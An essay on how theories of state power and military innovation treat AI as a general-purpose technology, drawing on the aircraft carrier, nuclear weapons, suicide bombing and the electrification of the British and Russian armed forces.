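# AI as a general-purpose technology in theories of state power and military innovation

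## How theories of state power count technology

Scholars of international relations have long used technology to help explain why some states grow stronger than others. Steam, electricity and the computer changed what economies could produce and how armed forces could fight, and each change left some states better placed than their rivals. Most scholars in the field now treat artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, as an input to national capability, their measure of the resources a state can turn into economic or military power. The theories they apply to AI rest mostly on older cases, such as the aircraft carrier, the electrification of industry and the rise of Germany and the United States before 1914.

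AI is often compared to electricity. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google Brain, popularized the line "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech at Stanford, and by January 2020 a web search for the exact phrase returned about 37,000 hits. Ding and Dafoe (2021) report that count in *Engines of Power* with some impatience, because political scientists had done so little with the idea. They found 365 articles in the JSTOR database of academic journals that used the phrase "general purpose technology", of which 262 were in economics and 33 in political science and international relations combined.

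### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out the concept of a general-purpose technology in a 1992 working paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Scholars still cite it as the source. Most economists now define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has uses in most sectors and prompts changes in other technologies. The electric motor meets all three conditions.

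Room for improvement is the least distinctive condition, since nearly every technology has some. Economists have in mind a technology that opens a whole programme of research, as the motor did when it gave engineers decades of work. Pervasiveness requires a variety of uses as well as a wide range of users. People in almost every industry use screws, but they all use them to fasten one thing to another. Motors are also used across many industries, and they can drive a loom, a lift, a pump or a tram.

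The need for complementary innovation explains much of why general-purpose technologies are slow to deliver their benefits. In a steam-age factory, one central engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts saved very little energy. The large gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor, and this depended on other people inventing better machine tools and better ways of storing electricity. The motor's value lay largely in these other changes, so counting it only as a cheaper source of power would have missed most of the benefit.

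The boundary of the category is less clear. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, but many dual-use technologies are too narrow to qualify. Ding and Dafoe consider aircraft too narrow because an aircraft engine does only a few kinds of job, even though aircraft kept improving and changed the technologies around them. As a rough linguistic check, they note that people speak of the electrification or computerization of an army but have no such word for the aircraft engine. They concede that technologies can be general-purpose to different degrees and that some scholars do count aircraft.

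The definition also has a harder problem. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's later book, the political scientist Daniel Drezner complains that scholars can apply the label only in hindsight. Without a way to identify general-purpose technologies in advance, he writes, preferring them to other explanations of national success is "a distinction without a difference". That seems too strong for history, where everyone can see how far electricity spread. But it is a fair objection to forecasting, and it applies to any claim that AI already qualifies.

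### Invention, adoption, diffusion

People often don't distinguish between invention, adoption and diffusion, which can happen decades apart. Invention is the creation of something new. Adoption happens when an organization takes up a technology and changes its own practices to use it, so a factory owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts had only partly adopted the motor. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across a country's firms, sectors or armed services, or between countries.

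Inventors had a working electric generator in 1871, but American industry did not electrify widely until decades later (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Computers were also slow to raise measured productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains appeared there in the 1990s. Part of the delay comes from a shortage of trained people. Someone has to turn rapidly changing know-how into routines that an ordinary engineer can learn, and universities have tended to build the discipline after the technology arrived, as they did with electrical engineering and computer science.

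The sequence from invention to diffusion matters for theories of power because the country that invents a technology may not be the one that adopts it most widely. Comparing the same two states in the same year, an observer who counts patents may judge a different state to be ahead than one who counts electrified factories.

A technology also differs from a military innovation, which is a change in how a force fights. Armed forces have drawn many innovations from the computer, which they use to simulate battles, manage supplies and aim weapons. Each of these uses required different units to change different habits. Researchers usually study one such change at a time. Ding and Dafoe point to a systematic review of 60 cases, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not include electricity. The omission is partly a matter of definition, because a list of changes in how forces fight has an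 obvious place for a particular weapon but not for electricity, which many such changes rely on.

### Two ways to measure capability

Anyone who claims that one state is overtaking another needs a way to measure the power of each. According to the Relative National Power project at the University of Denver, the two most popular measures in quantitative research are the Composite Index of National Capability and the size of the economy, usually given as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year.

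The political scientist J. David Singer devised the Composite Index in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars and the states that fight them. It has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. As Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* explains, the compilers convert a state's figure on each component into a share of the world total and then average the six shares. In symbols, with $x_{i,k}$ for the amount of component $k$ that state $i$ has,

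$$\text{CINC}_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{i,k}}{\sum_j x_{j,k}}$$

The data's main attraction is that they run from 1816 to 2022, so a researcher can compare Bismarck's Germany and present-day China on one scale. But the measures are somewhat crude. The definition of military personnel that Our World in Data reproduces covers troops under the command of the national government on 1 January, and it counts a conscript the same as a pilot. The score is also a simple average, so one bad entry can distort it. An earlier version of the data listed Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15200 instead of 1004, which raised its overall score from 0.05 to 0.11.

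The index also puts China well ahead of the United States in 2007, at about 0.199 to 0.142, although China's GDP was then far below half of the American figure. Population and heavy industry account for this result. Few people at the time would have called China the stronger state, so either they were wrong or the index did not measure what they meant by strength.

Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), took the second view and extended it to GDP. Population and GDP are gross figures, he argued, but a state can use only its net resources, which are what remains after it has met its liabilities. A country with a huge population has to feed, police and govern its people before it can spend anything on competing with other states. History gives the argument some support. For centuries, according to *Unpacking China's GDP*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies,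 China and India each accounted for between a quarter and a third of world output. Yet Britain, whose economy was much smaller than China's, defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42.

Nobody publishes a full national balance sheet of that kind over two centuries, so Beckley uses a stand-in. He multiplies GDP by GDP per head:

$$\text{score}=\text{GDP}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}}$$

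GDP stands for the size of the economy, and GDP per head for how efficiently the country produces and how much it can spare.

China's projected GDP for 2026 is 65% of America's, but on Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, China stands at roughly 10% of the United States. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*, drawing on projections by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts American GDP at $31.8 trillion and Chinese GDP at about $20.7 trillion. Euronews (2026) reports similar, rounder figures from the IMF's April projections. If American GDP and population are both set at 1, China's GDP is 0.65 and its population about 4, so its GDP per head is about 0.1625. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.1625 gives 0.106.

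If China's GDP is $r$ times the American figure and its population is four times as large, its score on Beckley's measure is $r^2/4$ times the American score. If the two GDPs were equal, China would score a quarter as much as the United States, and it would need twice the American GDP to draw level. As an illustration, if the ratio of Chinese to American GDP rose by 3% a year from 2026 and the population ratio stayed constant, the two GDPs would be equal around 2041 and the two Beckley scores around 2064.

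Forecasts of when China will overtake the United States therefore depend on the measure of power used, a choice readers may not notice. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) finds 26 scenarios in which Chinese capabilities pass American ones before 2060, most often in the early 2040s. The Composite Index dates the overtaking to before 2007. For GDP, the date also depends on how Chinese output is converted into dollars. The figures above use market exchange rates, which don't account for the lower prices of many things in China. CSIS reports that on price-adjusted GDP, China already had the largest share of the world economy in 2024, at about 19%. Price-adjusted GDP is probably the better guide to a state's ability to pay soldiers and build ships at home, and market-rate GDP to its ability to buy what it must import.

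Beckley's measure has weaknesses of its own. Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) debated it in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published it. Two problems follow from the formula itself. Because GDP enters twice, overstating a country's GDP by 10% overstates its score by 21%, which is a problem for China because the accuracy of its statistics is disputed. And if two states have equal GDP, the one with a tenth of the population scores ten times as high, even though a larger population might well be an advantage in a long war of attrition.

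The measures differ even more in how they count technology. If a general-purpose technology spreads through a country and raises output per person by 20%, with no change in population, GDP rises by 20%. Beckley's score rises by 44%, because it multiplies GDP by GDP per person and both go up. The Composite Index does not change unless the country also makes more steel, burns more energy or spends more on its armed forces. A building full of AI chips would add to that index mainly through the energy used to run them. Beckley's measure is the most sensitive of the three to the successful adoption of technology, but it reflects this only once the gains appear in national income, which took decades for electricity and computers.

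### The form the theories share

The measures share an assumption that a state's power rises with its resources and with how well its firms and armed forces adopt technology, and that the state decides how to use that power. In this view, technology expands what a government can do but has no part in the choice between uses such as conquest, deterrence and hospitals. Four theories develop this view differently.

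- Adoption-capacity theory, from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, holds that the money and the organizational change an innovation demands decide which armed forces adopt it and who gains.
- Leading-sector theory holds that the state dominating the newest fast-growing industries becomes the leading power.
- Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory holds that the state spreading a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains most.
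- Power-transition theory holds that war between great powers is likeliest when a dissatisfied challenger nears or passes the leading state in capability.

Ding uses "power transition" to mean one economy overtaking another, and he wants to explain why it happens. Power-transition theorists start from the overtaking and ask whether it leads to war. A person could accept Ding's explanation of how states rise and still reject the idea that overtaking leads to war.

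Scholars now include AI agents among the technologies these theories cover. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Given a faulty program to repair, an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, whereas a simple chatbot would write one answer and stop. In the form these theories share, an agent has the same place as an electric motor. Organizations adopt it, it makes them more productive or more effective, and the state they belong to gains. Motors could spread only where people had trained the engineers, but Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, writing in the same set of reviews as Drezner, ask whether AI might spread differently, by replacing workers and replicating itself.

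## The aircraft carrier and the theory of adoption capacity

Horowitz usually uses the aircraft carrier to illustrate the gap between inventing a technology and adopting it. Britain's Royal Navy built the first carrier in 1918, when it was also the best navy in the world at fighting with battleships. A quarter of a century later, its carrier crews in the Pacific were learning their procedures from the Americans.

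### From spotter to mobile airfield

The Royal Navy first wanted aircraft for scouting. *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (1994) describes how the Admiralty turned down the Wright brothers, began building airships in 1908, and gave aeroplanes much the same job when it finally took them seriously. In the First World War, pilots took off from platforms on warships but at first could not land back on them. Experiments with landing led to ships with a clear deck. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, counts HMS Furious, a converted battlecruiser, as the first carrier. Japan also has some claim to priority, though its aircraft were seaplanes that took off from the water. Kowner, in *Passing the Baton*, dates the first air attack from the sea to September 1914, when planes from the Japanese ship Wakamiya struck the German base at Qingdao.

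The Royal Navy wanted carriers mainly to help its battleships shoot. The guns fired so far that nobody aboard could see where the shells fell, but an observer in an aircraft could see and report it. This was a reasonable use of aircraft at the time. Van Tol (1997) points out in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* that the bombs of the 1920s could not sink a battleship. Torpedoes could, but attacking with them was nearly suicidal.

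The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and a much wider ocean to cross, and came to see the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. The Americans started late, with no carrier in commission when the naval powers signed the Washington treaty limiting their fleets in 1922. American officers did much of their early thinking in war games at the Naval War College in Newport. They found that a carrier delivers its force in pulses, which gives a large advantage to the side that strikes first with the most aircraft. In 1925 Captain Joseph Reeves, who had run the college's tactics department, took command of the experimental carrier Langley and worked out how to launch and land more planes. The navy considered Langley an operational ship by 1926, and two much larger carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, took part in the fleet exercises of 1929–31, but the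 carriers were still not an independent striking force. Van Tol dates the mature concept of such a force to 1944, after years of trial and error.

British carriers struck on their own early in the Second World War. In November 1940 their aircraft put half of the Italian battle fleet out of action at Taranto for the loss of two planes, a year before Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor. Yet in a 1941 book that acknowledged Taranto, Admiral Sir Reginald Bacon still called the aeroplane an auxiliary. The Royal Navy began to adopt American carrier doctrine in 1943 and needed about a year to get used to it. Its own carriers had the advantage of armoured decks, which let them resume flying within hours of a kamikaze attack, though the weight of the armour meant they carried fewer aircraft.

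Later navies knew what carriers were for but still found them hard to use. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. When Horowitz (2018) described China's progress in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, its navy had worked on carrier warfare for two decades and was only starting to become competent. He attributes the difficulty to integration, because the crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet all at once.

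### Why the inventor lost its lead

Horowitz's explanation is that the Royal Navy was too good at using battleships. Its admirals had made their careers in them and judged the carrier by how well it could support them. This is probably true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because American admirals had made their careers in battleships too.

Van Tol's history suggests that control over aircraft and careers mattered at least as much. During the First World War, the British government merged the flying services of the army and navy into the Royal Air Force (RAF). The naval airmen who had experimented with strikes from carriers transferred to the RAF, where promotion depended on believing in the strategic bomber. The RAF also controlled the supply of naval aircraft and opposed increasing the number of aircraft that carriers could hold. No naval officer commanded even a flight, a small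 unit of aircraft, in the Fleet Air Arm until 1927. The US Navy, by contrast, set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 that controlled its own funding, and Admiral William Moffett led it from its founding until he died in 1933. A 1925 law reserved command of carriers and naval air stations for aviators, so ambitious young officers could fly without giving up hope of a senior post.

Going first also put Britain at a disadvantage. It had built its early carriers before anyone understood what sustained flying from a ship required, and it lacked the money to replace them. The ships limited the design of the aircraft, which limited the tactics, so the navy was, in van Tol's words, "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". The Americans were partly lucky. Lexington and Saratoga were large because they had begun as battlecruisers, which the Washington treaty prevented the United States from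 finishing.

The Royal Navy was strongly attached to battleships, had little control over its aircraft, and had unsuitable ships. A single case can't show how much each factor contributed to its problems with carriers, but a lack of inventiveness was never the cause. According to Hone, a professor at the Naval War College, the Royal Navy developed three more innovations for operating jets from carriers after the war, and the US Navy adopted those too.

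### Two kinds of demand

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) built adoption-capacity theory around such cases. The theory covers only major military innovations, those that matter to leading armed forces. Carrier warfare is one of these innovations, while the carrier itself is only the hardware. Each innovation has a demonstration point, his term for the first use that shows other forces roughly what it can do, such as Hiroshima for nuclear weapons.

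How an innovation then spreads depends on its financial intensity and the organizational capital it requires. Financial intensity is the money and other resources that adopters must raise. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware, but also on whether the technology has a civilian market. Only armed forces wanted stealth aircraft, so few states could share the cost or copy the work, whereas merchants wanted railways and helped pay to spread them around the world. Horowitz later applied this contrast to AI. Organizational capital is a force's ability to change its doctrine, training and careers to suit the innovation.

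YRIS's *Book Review*, a long critique of the book in a student journal of international affairs, sets out the condition for success. A state must have at least as much of both resources as the innovation requires. In symbols, with $F_i$ and $O_i$ for the financial and organizational capital of state $i$, and $f_k$ and $o_k$ for what innovation $k$ demands, the state can adopt successfully if

$$F_i \ge f_k \quad\text{and}\quad O_i \ge o_k$$

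Both conditions must hold, so a navy that cannot reorganize itself will fail however much it spends. Horowitz adds that a state's interests, information, threats and domestic politics affect whether it tries at all.

He uses three indicators of organizational capital:

- Critical task focus is how broadly a force defines its purpose, which he judges from its internal documents. A force that confuses its purpose with one method of achieving it will find change hard. His example is the US Army in Vietnam, whose attachment to firepower made it slow to learn counterinsurgency.
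- Experimentation is how much a force spends on trying out disruptive ideas, which he takes from budgets.
- Organizational age is the time since the state last changed its regime or lost a major war. Horowitz expects older organizations to have more people with a stake in existing methods and more committees able to block a change.

To estimate how much organizational capital an innovation demands, he looks at how much the first force to adopt it had.

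High financial demands favour states that are already rich, while low financial demands threaten those states. High organizational demands slow an innovation's spread further and prolong the first-mover advantage, the gain from adopting early. Together these claims give the following predictions.

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Horowitz's case | Spread | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
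| High | High | Carrier warfare | Very slow, with few adopters | Rich forces able to reorganize, for a long time |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Slow until costs fall | Rich states, over everyone else |
| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Uneven | Young or flexible organizations, over established ones |
| Low | Low | None | Fast | Nobody for long |

The book's remaining case, the battleship, falls in the middle on both counts. The all-big-gun Dreadnought made older fleets obsolete, which gave an opening to newer naval powers such as Germany that had fewer old ships to replace. How quickly an innovation spreads also affects the kind of war that follows. The war may be short if only one side has the innovation, and the fighting is likely to be more intense if both do.

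States that don't adopt an innovation still have to respond to it. They can look for a way to counter it, ally with or against the state that has it, or stay out of the competition. Most naval powers reacted to the carrier in one of these ways. Horowitz finds that far more countries have chosen submarines and anti-ship missiles than carriers, according to a review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Air University's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

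The limited spread of carriers is good evidence for the theory, though the result depends partly on how Horowitz counts adoption. The reviewer in YRIS objects that he requires something like a full American carrier group for successful adoption, so France, with a smaller but capable carrier, counts as having failed. If adoption were measured by degree, several countries would count as partial adopters, and the theory would have to explain how far each one got.

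### Nuclear weapons and suicide bombing

Nuclear weapons and suicide bombing are useful tests because each makes a heavy demand of one kind and a light demand of the other.

A nuclear programme is enormously expensive, but a state need not reorganize its armed forces around the bomb to benefit from it. Even a crude weapon gives its owner great power, and the state can spread the spending over many years, which it could not do with a carrier. Horowitz therefore predicts that few states will acquire nuclear weapons and that these weapons will widen the gap between the great powers and the rest. He also predicts that more states will acquire them over time, as information leaks out and more scientists gain experience. The record broadly fits these predictions. Many states that could have built a bomb instead accepted American protection and the obligations of an alliance.

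North Korea is an awkward case for the theory because it built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world. Falling costs explain some of this, but the YRIS reviewer argues that a government that wants the bomb badly enough will find the money, since states can choose to spend 1% or 10% of their income on defence. South Korea was getting richer, but it gave up its programme once the United States extended its nuclear protection. Neither country refutes Horowitz, who claims only that capacity is necessary for adoption, but in both cases the desire for a bomb seems to have mattered more than the cost.

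Suicide bombing makes the opposite demands. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, cites an estimate of $150 for the materials of one bomb, so money should not be a barrier. But the organizational change is drastic, because a group must recruit people who will certainly die, replace training in escape and interrogation with preparation for death, and accept the loss of members who may have valuable skills. Established groups such as the Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA did not adopt the tactic, and the Palestinian group Fatah adopted it long after its younger rival Hamas. Groups could also learn it from one another. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where the Lebanese group Hezbollah apparently trained some of them.

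Horowitz tested this on 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He measured a group's organizational age as the years from its founding to 2006. After he allowed for the groups' motives, regions and links to al-Qaeda, each additional year of age lowered the odds of adoption by about 5%, and ten years lowered them by almost 40%. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adoption was between 50% and 60% in the first five years and only 15% by year 22. Among secular groups it never exceeded 7.5%, and the effect of age was not statistically significant. This is a weakness, because a theory about how organizations become rigid should apply to secular groups as well. Horowitz suggests that secular groups may have lacked the networks through which religious groups passed on the know-how.

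*The spread of military innovations* reanalyses the case and concludes that it does not support the theory. Gilli and Gilli object partly to the measure of age, which gives a score of 23 to a group that was founded in 1983 and broke up within a year, although it never had time to become a bureaucracy. They also object that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), they argue that these groups may have formed because their members already wanted to fight that way, in which case their youth does not explain why they adopted suicide bombing.

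They also object that the test assumes every group wanted the tactic and that those without it were unable to adopt it. They added a measure of the incentive to adopt, the number of armoured vehicles each group's enemy had per hundred soldiers, reasoning that a well-protected enemy is harder to hit by ordinary means. With this measure included, Horowitz's variable was not statistically significant at the usual level in seven of their nine models.

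Horowitz replied that the theory depends on whether a group formed before or after the tactic first appeared, in the early 1980s. He added that armoured vehicles are a poor measure of how well a state guards a police station or a bus, and that Gilli and Gilli's vehicle data ended in 2001, before the decade with the most attacks. The point about armoured vehicles is fair, but he concedes a good deal in defending the age measure, because a group that formed after 1983 had examples to copy from the start, whether or not it was flexible. The measure therefore can't separate flexibility from exposure to those examples. The case remains suggestive, and Gilli and Gilli accept that organizational obstacles slow the spread of other innovations, such as drone warfare.

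### Recognizing organizational capital in advance

The dispute over age is part of a wider objection that the theory may be circular. If researchers infer a force's organizational capital only from whether it changed, they cannot use organizational capital to explain the outcome. The YRIS reviewer thinks the theory risks this because Horowitz never defines organizational capital directly. He borrows the idea from business research, where it means what remains of a firm's market value after subtracting its physical assets, and that remainder can include almost anything.

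Horowitz writes that, to avoid a tautology, a researcher must measure capacity just before an innovation appears, and his three indicators are meant to make this possible. For example, a historian could assess the Royal Navy's capacity in 1918 from its papers and budgets, without knowing what later happened at Taranto.

The indicators give mixed results for the carrier. Critical task focus and experimentation both fit the American navy's overtaking of the British. British officers were committed to a battle between lines of battleships, and Britain had little to match the American games at Newport and trials aboard Langley. Organizational age can't explain the difference, because by 1918 neither country had changed its regime or lost a major war for over a century, so both navies count as old. The Soviet state dated only from 1917, which should have made its navy more adaptable than the American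 one. Perhaps the Soviet navy scored badly enough on the other indicators to cancel this out, but then the result depends on how much weight the researcher gives each indicator.

The estimate of what an innovation requires also relies partly on hindsight. Horowitz bases it on the first force to adopt the innovation. For carrier warfare, this must be one of the navies that used the carrier as a mobile airfield, not the Royal Navy, which had the ship but used it for spotting. Nobody in 1918 could have known which navy to examine, because the carrier's most important use was still unknown. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a proven innovation spreads than at judging a technology whose military use is still unsettled.

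### Rival explanations

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), expected much less variation. He argued that states compete for survival and so quickly copy whatever works for the most successful among them. Prussia's use of railways, rifles and the telegraph fits this fairly well. All the European powers had these technologies by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces rapidly, and the others then adapted their own armies. The spread of carriers fits Waltz's account badly. If states want to imitate for the reason Waltz gives but may fail for the reasons Horowitz gives, imitation should be quick mainly where an innovation demands little. Unfortunately, Horowitz's book has no case of that kind.

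Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen both looked for the source of change within the state. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen argued that armed forces seldom reform themselves and that civilian leaders push them to do so when foreign threats grow. The American case partly supports him. Congress passed the law on aviator commanders, and public campaigners for air power, above all General Billy Mitchell, pressed the navy to show what its aircraft could do. But British politicians also intervened when they created the RAF, which took the air arm away from the navy that had invented the carrier. This suggests that civilian pressure can also hold innovation back.

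Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that peacetime innovation succeeds when senior officers create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Van Tol's evidence closely matches this argument. American aviators could rise to command ships, while British ones had to leave for the RAF or accept a poor career in the navy. Of these explanations, Rosen's probably accounts best for why the US Navy overtook the British one. It explains the worldwide pattern less well, since most navies never had a carrier on which a young officer could make a career. Horowitz's theory covers those navies as well, and a promotion path could be part of organizational capital.

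In 2019, Andrea and Mauro Gilli offered a different explanation for slow imitation. They argued that modern weapons have become so complex that a rival can't catch up just by buying, stealing or reverse-engineering the leader's designs. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of the engineers and firms that made the parts work together, and spies can't easily copy it. A navy with plenty of money, young officers and no attachment to battleships could still fail because it lacked that experience. The Soviet failure with carriers fits this explanation at least as well as one about rigid habits. Horowitz cites the Gillis' work on the difficulty of copying stealth technology. If they are right, a force's capacity to adopt a complex weapon depends heavily on the industry behind it, which none of Horowitz's three indicators measures.

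## Electricity in the British and Russian armed forces

The Gillis argue that building complex weapons requires industrial experience. Ding and Dafoe give industry an even larger role. In *Engines of Power*, they argue that an armed force gains from a general-purpose technology largely in proportion to the civilian industry it can draw on. Their case study is electricity, which appears on almost every historian's list of general-purpose technologies.

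The argument first appeared as a preprint in 2021, and the *European Journal of International Security* published a revised version in February 2023. The revision adds evidence on how armies depended on civilian electricians. It also states the main claim more cautiously, which matters for the dispute over whether general-purpose technologies help weaker states catch up.

The theory rests on an analogy with economics. Ding and Dafoe treat the branches of an armed force as industries, and military effectiveness, meaning how well a force turns resources into fighting power, as productivity. They call the process a general-purpose military transformation. They expect the technology to have many military uses, to strengthen armed forces indirectly by raising industrial output, and to have its largest effects after a long delay. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because army units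 don't compete in a market, most of their money comes from one budget, and their effectiveness is much harder to measure than a factory's output.

### Many uses, few of them foreseen

French troops used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870–71, and other countries soon fitted them to ships and harbour forts to defend against night attacks. In 1898 all the forts of New York harbour received dynamos, an early kind of generator, to power their searchlights.

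Electricity also changed how battleships fired. On older ships the guns operated independently. Electrical instruments allowed a central station to calculate the range for all of them, and a single trigger could then fire them together, which was called director firing. By 1914 every ship in the British battle fleet had a central station and about half had director firing. The Dreadnought's advantage, heavy gunfire at long range, depended on this kind of central control. Horowitz treats the Dreadnought as an innovation in its own right, whereas Ding and Dafoe treat it as one of many things electricity affected.

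Radio probably mattered more than either. In 1904, Russian operators jammed Japanese battleships' transmissions, which the published article calls the first demonstration of electronic warfare. In the First World War, the British tracked German submarines by their radio traffic. Arthur Hezlet, whose history of electronics at sea is the source of much of the naval evidence, reports a judgement that this tracking was the most important single factor in the submarines' defeat.

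Experts and popular writers had mostly predicted that electricity would produce war-winning weapons, and few people had expected it to matter in these ways. In 1891 the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine so deadly that it would bring peace to the world. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would have made guns as obsolete as the bow and arrow. The idea lasted into the 1930s, when the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate rumours of a German death ray. He thought a death ray unlikely and turned to the more promising problem of detecting objects by radio, which led to radar.

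Professionals also misjudged how electricity would be used. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, did much to electrify the US Navy. Yet Ding and Dafoe quote him as asserting in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". He also expected electric motors to dominate ship propulsion, but mechanical drive did instead, except in submarines.

There is good evidence that electricity had many uses, but less evidence of how much they mattered in total. Hezlet classed electric lighting, electric firing and electric power for moving guns as minor uses, in which electricity was only slightly better than the alternatives. Ding and Dafoe reply that a general-purpose technology is important because such improvements accumulate. That may be right, but they don't add the improvements up, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The case for a large direct effect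 therefore depends heavily on radio and centralized gunfire.

### Factories and war production

Electric motors supplied just under 5% of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could standardize the flow of work and expand their plants, which made mass production easier.

The two world wars consumed mass-produced weapons in enormous numbers. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the United States, the War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial centres to leave more for war factories. American industry built over 250,000 planes during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

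These figures show that industrial output mattered in both wars, but they don't isolate electricity's contribution. A country that starts a war with 154 planes and then decides to build an air force will make many more planes whether or not its factories use electricity. Ding and Dafoe also write that electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, too late to explain British factory output in 1918, so the Second World War is the better example.

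The motor figures also fit badly with their claim that American electrification did not take off until the 1920s, even by its share of horsepower. A rise from 5% to 55% by 1919 looks like an earlier take-off. That share probably rose before productivity did because owners were slow to rebuild their plants. The published article omits the two motor figures but keeps the claim about the 1920s.

Economists also disagree about the size of the productivity gain. Ristuccia and Solomou studied electricity use in British, French, German, Japanese and American manufacturing and questioned whether it brought the benefits others attribute to it. Petralia later measured adoption by patents instead of use and found a general boost to productivity. Measures of use can hide differences in how well industries use the technology. Electricity's share of German manufacturing horsepower rose from 20% in 1907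 to 76% in 1933, a rate similar to the American one, but German industry used its new systems less efficiently and stayed less productive.

### How long armed forces took

To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe trace two applications of electricity, radio and electric firing, in an early and a late adopter. They count from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888 for radio and from the alternating-current induction motor of 1886 for electric firing.

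| Application | Entered service | First used in war | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, British fleet | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | 1914, Royal Navy, though coverage was patchy |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with very poor results | 1938, German air force |
| Electric firing in navies | Early 1870s, Royal Navy | First World War | By 1914, half of the British battle fleet |
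| Electric firing in armies | 1950s, electrically powered miniguns | Vietnam War, 1960s | 1960s, when the United States procured 10,000 miniguns |

The early adopters needed decades, and the navy rows support the argument fairly well. The other two rows exaggerate the delay. Air forces could not have adopted radio in 1888 because aeroplanes did not yet exist. The minigun is a rapid-fire machine gun that happens to use an electric motor, so its arrival in the 1950s is weak evidence that armies were slow to adopt technology that battleships had in 1914. The starting date for electric firing is also odd, since the Royal Navy introduced it more than a decade before the motor that supposedly made it possible.

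The US Navy's experience with radio is better evidence because it shows why the delay occurred. The navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. A captain at sea had been master of his ship, and senior officers saw that radio would let people ashore give him orders. The navy preferred to keep its existing chain of command, much as factory owners had kept their shafts and belts.

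Armed forces were also short of skilled people. Fiske proposed a corps of naval and military electricians in 1890, but nobody formed one until the war with Spain eight years later, when a vice-president of General Electric raised about a thousand volunteers. Ships' electrical systems kept growing. A first-class British warship of the 1880s had three dynamos, each supplying 16 kilowatts (200 amps at 80 volts). After the Second World War, a single generator on a comparable ship could supply 1,000 kilowatts. Britain set up a separate army corps for electrical and mechanical repairs in 1942, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 officers and men.

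Ding and Dafoe date the end of the transformation to the Second World War, when electricity had spread across a wide range of military uses. They attribute later advances in electronics to the transistor, which began a new transformation in the 1940s. Any such end date is partly a matter of choice, and the length of the delay depends on that choice.

### Russia's lack of electrical industry

The third feature explains when armed forces benefit. To explain which ones benefit, Ding and Dafoe's preprint proposes the industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces able to draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Civilians have many more uses for the technology than soldiers do, so most of the engineers, investment and technical standards will be civilian. An armed force can build a particular device itself, but it can't easily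 reproduce a whole civilian industry.

The published version adds two American examples. Before the First World War, a sergeant-electrician in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The second example concerns electric current. Before 1898 the army used direct current in all its electrical projects, although civilian industry was changing to alternating current. Maintaining separate power systems for military posts became expensive, and the army eventually accepted the civilian standard.

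The main comparison is between Britain and Russia, both great powers in 1914. Many observers thought Russia's military strength was growing rapidly, but its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and bought essential parts, such as high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, from abroad. When the war cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

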